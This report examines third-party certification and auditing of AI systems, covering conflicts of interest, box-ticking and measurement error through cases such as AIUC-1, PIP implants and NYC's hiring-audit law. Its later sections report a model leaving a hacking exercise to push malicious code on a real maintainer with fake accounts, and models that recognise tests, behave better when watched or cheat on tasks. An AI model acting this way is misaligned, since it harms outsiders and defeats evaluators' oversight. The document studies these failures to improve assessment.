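AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For instance, AIUC could sell more certificates by keeping the requirements easy for most agents to meet. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* calls the credit rating agencies before 2008 the closest precedent. It adds that the outside auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have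 threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies could get better insurance terms by passing the audit, much as drivers do for having airbags. The reply has some merit in principle, because a rating agency that had to buy part of every investment it rated would have looked at them more carefully.

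But two imperfect sources suggest that AIUC does not pay the claims. According to Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC's exposure comes through commission and contingent commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, also reports that traditional insurers hold the risk on their balance sheets.

A contingent commission is a bonus that an insurer typically pays when claims on a group of policies stay low. Suppose 100 certified companies each pay £50,000 for cover, and AIUC receives 15% of the total as commission and another 5% in years when claims are low. If claims reached £10 million, the insurer would lose £5.75 million. AIUC would lose its £250,000 bonus but keep its £750,000 commission. These figures are invented, but any arrangement of this kind leaves AIUC with a small part of the loss.

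AIUC would also risk losing its insurance partner, which could hurt more than missing the bonus. The reputation argument applies here too, but now the insurer is judging AIUC. It has money at stake and access to the claims, so it is better placed than hospitals to notice a bad certificate. The insurer may be a better safeguard than AIUC's own exposure if it checks how AIUC tests agents.

However, insurers can protect themselves in ways that do nothing for patients, such as raising the premium, capping the payout or excluding a risk. They also lose nothing when a harmed patient never makes a claim, or when a certified company hasn't bought a policy. The claims record is still very short, because the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, the voice start-up ElevenLabs, did so only in early 2026. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, so for now AIUC has a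 strong reason to sign up as many companies as it can.

### Paying for audits of frontier developers

Some frontier developers admit that the present arrangement is poor. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and added that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

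Assessors can depend on developers for AI processing as well as fees. The non-profit evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI paid for the credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Few non-profits could afford many such investigations without a developer's help.

Desai objects that the White House accord does not define independence, so a firm could review controls it had helped design. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting an assessment, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

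Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, which may explain why Desai chose these remedies. A developer could satisfy all of them and still choose, pay and replace its auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators inside frontier companies keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the developer. The last condition would be hard to meet for a large consultancy, which might earn far more from installing a developer's models for customers than from evaluating those models.

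Even strict rules of this kind have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's more detailed guidelines, whose check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the developer while writing the report. Better rules could fix that, but the paper also raises a harder problem. Developers decide whom to invite back, so even an evaluator who takes no money has a reason to avoid offending them. In the ratings model, this future access is part of *F*.

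### How the remedies compare with Gujarat

Under Gujarat's old system, audit firms could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. Auditors falsified their readings despite these safeguards. This suggests that disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules are not enough on their own, although they cost little and would improve on the accord, which has none.

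A stronger reform is to make clients pay before they know the result. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that required this. Bolton and colleagues find in their model that paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but that an issuer can still withhold a bad rating and ask another agency. They would therefore also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer pays for. An agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, so somebody also has to check its methods.

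Payment in advance would change less for AI certificates than it did for ratings, because many assessors already charge whether or not the company passes, and Pellworth could still switch assessors next year. Publishing failed assessments would probably do more, because a hospital could then see that two assessors had failed Pellworth before another passed it.

With pooled funding, the client no longer pays the assessor directly. A proposal on the website Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the fund and set eligibility rules for assessors. The Gujarat researchers' reasoning suggests that this would achieve little if developers could still choose which eligible assessor the fund paid.

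The Federation of American Scientists proposes combining the two in a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, draw on industry fees and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. Of the AI proposals, this comes closest to the Gujarat system. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an advocate's case for licensed verifiers, favours a competitive market that companies opt into. That would leave clients with much of the power that the Gujarat system removed.

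The clearinghouse's fees would also be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop paying. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report even though the regulator could close them for it, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. If the clearinghouse were voluntary, the developers that most need a strict auditor might never get one. Illinois could avoid this by assigning auditors itself, since its audits are compulsory, but its law leaves the hiring to developers.

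Random assignment would also need adjustment for frontier AI. An auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, so replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind. An auditor with a fixed five-year term, which the developer could not end or renew, would have time to learn the systems and would not need to please the developer to keep the contract. The auditor could still hope to be hired by the developer afterwards, so the clearinghouse would need a rule about that too.

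Re-inspection and pay for accuracy are the two changes with some separate evidence behind them. Government oversight of auditors could include both, though neither is among the clearinghouse's four main recommendations. They only partly suit AI, because they depend on measuring the same thing twice. A second team could run the same 5,000 letters through the same version of Pellworth's system and count the wrong doses, but it could not re-measure whether a frontier developer's safety framework was adequate. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion on that question might teach them to guess what the other auditor will say.

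Re-inspecting the measurable part would be cheap. If repeating the tests cost £50,000 and a scheme did this for one certificate in five, it would add £10,000 to the average cost of a certificate. The scheme owner would have to choose the cases and keep them secret until the second team arrived. Developers would also have to keep a copy of the version that the first assessor tested, or nobody could tell whether different results came from a careless assessment or a change in the product.

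## Box-ticking: compliance on paper without safer systems

An assessor with no financial reason to please Pellworth could still issue a certificate that doesn't make patients safer. Box-ticking means meeting a standard's wording without reducing the risk the standard is meant to reduce. Even an honest company that needs a certificate by a deadline tends to do the cheapest thing that will satisfy the auditor, which is often to write a document.

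A company can comply on paper without making its system safer in three ways. Its documents may not match its practice, as when Pellworth's pharmacist skims 20 sample letters and signs for 200. It may meet a target without improving safety. If Pellworth promises to halve the number of dosing errors that doctors report, it can meet that target by making the report form harder to find. Or it may choose a scope for the certification that leaves out the hard part, for example by certifying the system only for adults even though the most dangerous mistakes involve children, whose doses depend on their weight. A diligent auditor can catch a false record, but often has no authority over a target or scope that the standard lets the company choose.

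### How PIP kept its certificate

The best-documented case of records that didn't match practice is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French maker of defective breast implants. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, its managers decided around 2000 to save money by replacing the required medical silicone gel with a much cheaper industrial one. They did this at random, so a woman could find out which gel her implants contained only by having them removed. By 2010 hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

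EU law required a notified body to assess PIP, and PIP chose and hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. The assessors had to audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, and return periodically to confirm that PIP still followed the approved system. They also had to examine the design file, which described the product. They could do all this without cutting open an implant. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company's role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing the final products.

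TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The notice gave employees time to hide the gel from inspectors. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling them to do so, as Richards reports in *Breast Implants Arrest Made*.

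Accounts differ on whether the paperwork could have exposed PIP. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP kept its industrial gel off its books and falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. But the French courts found a visible shortfall in its gel orders. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, relies on findings that the auditors had looked at purchase orders, that from 2002 PIP ordered too little approved gel for the implants it made, and that in 2004 it ordered none. According to the EU court's judgment, however, TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records.

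On either account, nobody compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it produced. TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and an auditor would also have had to allow for stock. Those difficulties might excuse an auditor for missing a small shortfall, but hardly for missing a year in which PIP ordered none of the gel.

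Doctors and an informant exposed the fraud. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), co-written by Afssaps, the French regulator responsible for implants, records that a surgeon in Marseille began reporting early ruptures in July 2008. The surgeon wrote to Afssaps that November and again in October 2009, and got an answer in March 2010. Meanwhile, one of the agency's experts had forwarded photographs of containers of an unapproved raw material. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that inspectors spent three days at the factory in March 2010 and found six discarded containers of industrial silicone. The agency suspended sales of the implants that month.

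The official injury statistics had shown little sign of a problem. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported ruptures in only about 0.11% of the PIP gel implants sold in France, which was within the range for competing brands. PIP itself had reported a steep rise in ruptures, but the agency discounted this because it thought PIP was reporting more fully than its competitors. By January 2012, the rate based on doctors' reports was about ten times higher, partly because the scandal had led people to look for ruptures and report them. Counting harms is therefore a poor substitute for inspection when few people report them.

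### What the EU's top court ruled

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP was bankrupt by then. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim, and a third asked the EU court what medical device law required of a notified body.

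In February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had the power, but no general duty, to make unannounced visits and to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. If they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that notified bodies' work exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

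This ruling does little against a company that hides evidence well, because the duty begins only when there is suspicious evidence, and announced visits make hiding it easier. In PIP's case, though, the French courts found that warning signs existed. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports the court's finding that comparing purchases with production would have revealed an obvious mismatch and led to surprise inspections. The court upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women.

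In May 2023 the Cour de cassation quashed several appeal judgments in whole or in part and sent the disputes to a court in Lyon. But it upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault from September 2006 at the latest. By then the auditors had repeatedly found problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. TÜV Rheinland correctly points out that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but it could have been both a victim and careless.

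PIP broke the rules outright, so the box-ticking was on the assessor's side. The assessor could follow normal procedure on all eight visits without finding out what was in the implants. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. If each audit had a 70% chance of finding the hidden gel, two in a decade would have had a 91% chance of catching PIP, while annual visits that PIP knew about in advance might never have caught it.

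### The 2026 dispute over SOC 2 reports

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 security reports, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results (IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). Delve disputes the claims and says its reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

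The accusation is not proof, and it doesn't show how common such practices are. But Delve's answer illustrates a problem for buyers. Honest auditors also use templates, so a hospital that received two nearly identical reports could not tell from the wording whether anyone had tested the controls. It would have to ask for details specific to the company, such as which departing employees the auditor had picked to check and when each one lost access. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face liability.

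### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a narrow scope can leave an audit requirement with little effect. The law, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The head of the city's enforcement agency told the council that an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and that the employer must publish information about the audit (Mayuga (2025), in *Oversight Hearing on the Impact of Automation*). The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

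The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

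Most of the others may not have been breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule the other factors. Suppose a recruiter sees a tool's score next to an applicant's CV. If the employer decides that the CV counts for more than the score, it needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that view, although the score may still settle most close decisions.

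An employer that posts nothing may therefore have no such tool, have one it considers exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

The employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. But doing so would invite a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer with a low ratio has a strong reason to decide that its tool is exempt. If employers do this, the published audits overrepresent tools with high ratios.

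*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice. If dropping one bad period raised the ratio for women from 0.76 to 0.82, the audit would look better while the tool kept treating applicants as before.

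In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

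The city depended largely on complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, operators routed only three correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Correct routing would have helped only to a limited extent, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Stricter enforcement should catch employers that hide tools the law covers, but not those whose tools fall outside its definition. To reach those employers, the city would have to change the definition or make employers explain why they consider a tool exempt.

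### Does management-system certification change anything?

The best evidence on whether certification changes more than paperwork comes from ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, which has the same outline as ISO/IEC 42001. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings than the surviving non-adopters. In the 2008 version of the paper, Levine and Toffel also found that injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

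These results are hard to reconcile with the view that certification is only paperwork, but they don't prove that the procedures caused the gains. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can increase sales even if nothing changes in the factory. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching can remove only differences that researchers can measure.

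Injuries, the outcome most relevant to safety, improved least. But ISO 9001 covers product quality, not worker safety, so any reduction in injuries was a side benefit. A standard aimed directly at AI risks might do more to reduce them. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need error rates from certified and uncertified developers before and after certification, but few developers publish their error rates.

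### Where an AI management-system audit is weakest

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is most open to box-ticking where the main evidence is a document or the company sets its own test. Automatic records, such as logs of who changed a model and when, are harder to fake. The table gives examples for Pellworth.

| Part of the audit | How Pellworth could pass without reducing the risk | A check that would help |
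|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certify only the part of the business that works on letters for adults | Compare the certificate with a list of everything Pellworth sells |
| Risk register | Copy a generic list of AI risks | Pick three risks and ask what Pellworth changed because of each |
| Human review | Have the pharmacist sign without reading | Hide letters with known errors among the samples |
| Objectives | Choose an error target that it already meets | Publish the target and the measured error rate |
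| Incident handling | Record few complaints | Compare Pellworth's log with the hospitals' own records |

Human review is probably the weakest point, because signing a letter is much quicker than reading it carefully. The kind of comparison that nobody made at PIP would work well here. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per letter, reviewing 200 letters for each of 12 releases a year takes 120 hours. If the pharmacist's timesheets show only 15 hours, the signatures are weak evidence of careful review. An auditor could find this discrepancy without knowing anything about language models.

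With an outcome test, an assessor could run 1,000 fresh referral notes through the system and count the wrong doses, without having to trust the pharmacist's records. The notes would have to be new and secret each time, or Pellworth could tune its system to the test without fixing its other mistakes. The assessor, not Pellworth, would also have to choose the mix of patients, or children might be left out again. Even a good test can miss rare failures, so it should supplement the audit of procedures, not replace it.

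Unannounced checks are easier for software than for factories because the assessor doesn't have to travel. Pellworth could agree in its contract to hand over the logs, the current version of the system and the review records for any release within two hours of a request. That would leave little time to fabricate a year of pharmacist's notes. Surprise checks were also part of the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution audits more accurate.

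The contract would have to protect patients' records, and some developers would object to giving outsiders access at short notice. But ISO/IEC 42001 would not need to change. A scheme owner could require both outcome tests and unannounced checks for its certificates, and a hospital group could insist on such a scheme.

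## Errors made by honest assessors

Suppose Pellworth's next assessor arrives unannounced, picks its own test letters and has nothing to gain from either result. It can still certify a letter-drafting system that harms patients (a false pass) or reject a safe one (a false fail), in which case the hospital's doctors go on writing every letter themselves and making their own mistakes. Because a false pass can end in a scandal and few people notice a false fail, an assessor that cares about its reputation will probably tolerate more false fails than is good for patients.

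### Rare failures

As with the 5,000 tests for AIUC-1, an assessor that finds no wrong dose in 5,000 letters can rule out only error rates above about 0.06%, or 3 divided by the number of tests. This shortcut works because, if a system gets the dose wrong in a fraction *p* of its letters, the chance that *n* randomly chosen letters contain no wrong dose is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 5,000 letters and a *p* of 0.06%, that chance is about 5%.

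Proving a lower rate takes far more work. To show that fewer than 1 letter in 100,000 has a wrong dose, the assessor would have to check 300,000 letters and find no wrong doses. A pharmacist who spent three minutes on each would need 15,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. The assessor could have another AI system check the letters, but then the result would depend on that system's judgement.

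Errors that affect small groups of patients are even harder to detect. If 5% of the 5,000 letters concern children, the assessor has seen only 250 children's letters, and the error rate for children could be as high as 1.2%. The assessor can add more children's letters, but only if it realises beforehand that children are a separate risk.

A small test can also fail a good system by chance. Suppose a standard allows one wrong dose per 1,000 letters. The table compares a good system, which gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 2,000 letters, with a bad one, which gets it wrong in 1 of every 500.

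| Letters tested | Wrong doses allowed | Chance that the good system fails | Chance that the bad system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 39% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

With only 1,000 letters, the assessor can reduce one kind of error by being stricter or more lenient, but this makes the other kind more common. Testing more letters reduces both.

Many AI tests do not account for this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method). Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

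### Tests that differ from real use

The calculations above hold only if the test letters are a random sample of the letters the hospital will actually need. In the same review, 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever examples are easiest to get. If Pellworth's assessor took all its referral notes from one teaching hospital that keeps tidy records, 5,000 correct letters would be weak evidence of how well the system handles notes from a clinic that sends scanned handwriting.

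Safety tests are also often much shorter than real tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. If an AI agent has to look up a patient's record, draft a letter and file it, a test with a single question could miss a mistake that appears only when the agent files the letter.

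A model's answers can differ greatly from its actions, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. The model went outside the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, using fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for the institute in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. An assessor that only asked questions would have wrongly passed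 it. Five of the six other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although its size depended on the wording of the question.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. One likely reason is that the models misread the tests' purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its score substantially in opposite directions. OpenAI published the study and would benefit if people believed that tests understate how safe models are. But few outside assessors could make this comparison, because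 they rarely see records of real use.

### Tests that measure something other than their name

A benchmark labelled "bias" may not measure bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such cases by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. The rankings from safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly.

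Two bias benchmarks may agree only weakly because they define bias in different but sensible ways, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either is faulty. But a buyer learns little from a certificate marked "tested for bias" unless it names the test.

BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure bias, ranked the models tested more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Developers of recent commercial models have often reported no other bias benchmark. A developer could therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reasoning but no fairer, and an honest assessor using that score would record an improvement.

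### When assessors disagree about the same system

Even with good questions, someone has to decide which answers are unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) comes closest to having several assessors judge the same AI system. The study used five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and its own automated scorer, an AI model instructed to recognise unsafe answers. Thirteen open-source models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers.

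Scorers from five benchmarks rated 97%, 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the answers to one set of prompts unsafe. The harshest scorer counted almost any reply as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details. The ratings differed this much even though all five benchmarks had taken their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies.

Differences in strictness would matter less if the scorers ranked the models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the harshest scorer, which barely distinguished between models, and compared rankings across the other four scorers and all the prompt sets. One model always ranked among the three safest, but a model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. Rankings were least stable in the middle, where a pass mark might well fall. The benchmarks agreed more about concrete harms such as fraud than about privacy,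 hate or political campaigning.

The scorers were AI models judging mostly small systems, so the figures do not measure how much human assessors would disagree. Nobody seems to have published a study in which several certification bodies assess the same AI product. A scheme owner could run one by paying three assessors to examine the same company separately and comparing their reports.

### How the choice of auditor changes the result

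Factory inspections provide much better data on human assessors. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands checking their suppliers' working conditions. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, underpayment and locked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The firm had visited every factory at least twice, so the researchers could compare different teams' results at the same factory.

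| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| The team's most highly trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no significant difference. Teams found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the gap could be due to chance, so there is reason not to expect too much from surprise alone.

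Most of these effects are small, but a factory just short of the pass mark could pass with one team and fail with another. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a higher count could sometimes mean that the auditor was overzealous. The firm also did not assign auditors at random, but it chose them mainly for their languages and availability, which makes it less likely that the strictest went to the worst factories.

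The result for returning auditors complicates the case for giving a frontier developer's auditor a fixed term of several years. The firm could keep the contract and its knowledge of the developer's systems while sending some new people each year.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes work out for itself that it is being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether eight models would attack outsiders. Anthropic's newer models did so far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct, so the researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or only better at spotting tests.

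According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in crediting its training, but both organisations had unredacted records of the incident and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. So in this case two expert teams could agree on what a model did and still differ on how safe its successors are.

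A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which can produce a false pass. If it thinks the people in an exercise are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the result can be a false fail. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such bad behaviour seriously. Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that a real person was simulated, and a model could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

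A small experiment suggests that the problem is growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two later Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. A one-line note that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the note revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that two other developers' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

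This is less of a problem for Pellworth's assessor than for the auditor of a frontier developer, because the assessor can use ordinary referral notes, which look the same in a test as in a hospital. Tests for catastrophic behaviour have to stage rare and dangerous situations, which are much harder to make convincing.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises also show how much can change between versions of a model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A certificate for the whole product line based on GPT-5.5's result would have been seriously misleading by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

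These figures are subject to the same uncertainty about whether the model recognized the test. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real target. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is no more reassuring, because when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. A more capable successor could get past those obstacles, so a perfect score for one version may not predict how the next will behave.

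Even a fast assessment covers a model for only part of its life. Suppose an assessor takes two months to test a model, the certificate lasts a year and the developer releases a new model every four months. The certificate then describes the newest model for only two of its twelve months. Research findings also go out of date quickly; a new release overturned one of peralice's earlier findings within four days.

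### Remedies and their limits

Deeper access helps most with models that recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full written reasoning, which they consider crucial to understanding the incident. An assessor that saw only the models' actions would have recorded a large improvement in the newer versions without learning that those versions suspected a test. The lightest of the AI Assurance Levels, which relies mainly on queries and some internal documents, might not give assessors this reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers still lacked the information about training they needed to explain the incident confidently.

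An assessor with more access also has more to overlook. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It discovered only while preparing files for METR, the non-profit evaluator, that it had left out another set of records, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

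The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, suggests matching the depth of an outside assessment to the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This is sensible, but the forum leaves the choice of depth to developers, who cannot always predict where an outsider will find a problem.

Retesting after every change would keep certificates current, and it need not take as long as the first assessment. Suppose a pharmacist has confirmed the doses in 5,000 letters. When Pellworth updates its system, the assessor can run the same referral notes through it and compare the doses automatically. If the doses differ in 40 letters, the pharmacist has to read only those 40, which takes two hours instead of 250. The assessor would have to keep the notes secret and add tests for anything the old version could not do, such as prescribing for a new group of patients.

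A certificate could also state how confident the assessor is. Pellworth's might replace "passed" with: "We found no wrong doses in 5,000 letters for adults at three hospitals, using version 4.2. The error rate for similar letters is below 0.06% with 95% confidence." The hospital could then see that the test hadn't covered letters for children.

Stating a range is most useful when a test is small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. This range accounts only for random variation. No formula gives the chance that the model recognised the test or that the test measured the wrong thing, so the assessor has to explain those doubts in words.

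Better-qualified assessors would avoid some mistakes. In 2025 DSIT counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, relatively few of them independent third-party firms. Buyers have little information to help them choose between companies, which supports the department's plan to start by certifying individual professionals. But the government that published the plan left office in 2026, and its successor may have other priorities.

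In the factory data, specific training in auditing was associated with more recorded violations, but graduate degrees were not, so an exam in practical skills would probably make such a qualification more useful than requiring an advanced degree would. The factory researchers did not know which violations were really there, but examiners could plant 20 faults in an AI system and count how many each candidate found and how many false alarms they raised.

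Training assessors cannot make up for giving them a badly chosen task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed outside assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk and neglect the harms that most affect people.

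## Would one standard make certification stricter or more fragile?

Even a well-designed assessment sometimes passes an unsafe system, and a developer that can try several assessments has several chances to be passed wrongly. Suppose Pellworth's letter-drafting system is unsafe and Pellworth can apply for certification against two standards. Each assessment has a 20% chance of missing the problem, independent of the other's result.

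If hospitals accept either certificate, Pellworth can apply for one and, if it fails, try the other. It fails both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so its chance of a false pass is 36%. With one standard and one attempt, the chance is 20%. If hospitals require both certificates, the chance is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but safe systems also fail more often. If each assessment passes 95% of safe systems, 90% pass both.

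Real standards are unlikely to be independent, because their writers read the same research and borrow each other's tests. Let *q* be the chance that the second assessment misses the problem if the first missed it. The chance of a false pass is 0.4 − 0.2*q* if hospitals accept either certificate and 0.2*q* if they require both.

| *q* | Either certificate is enough | Only one standard exists | Both certificates are compulsory |
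|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 36% | 20% | 4% |
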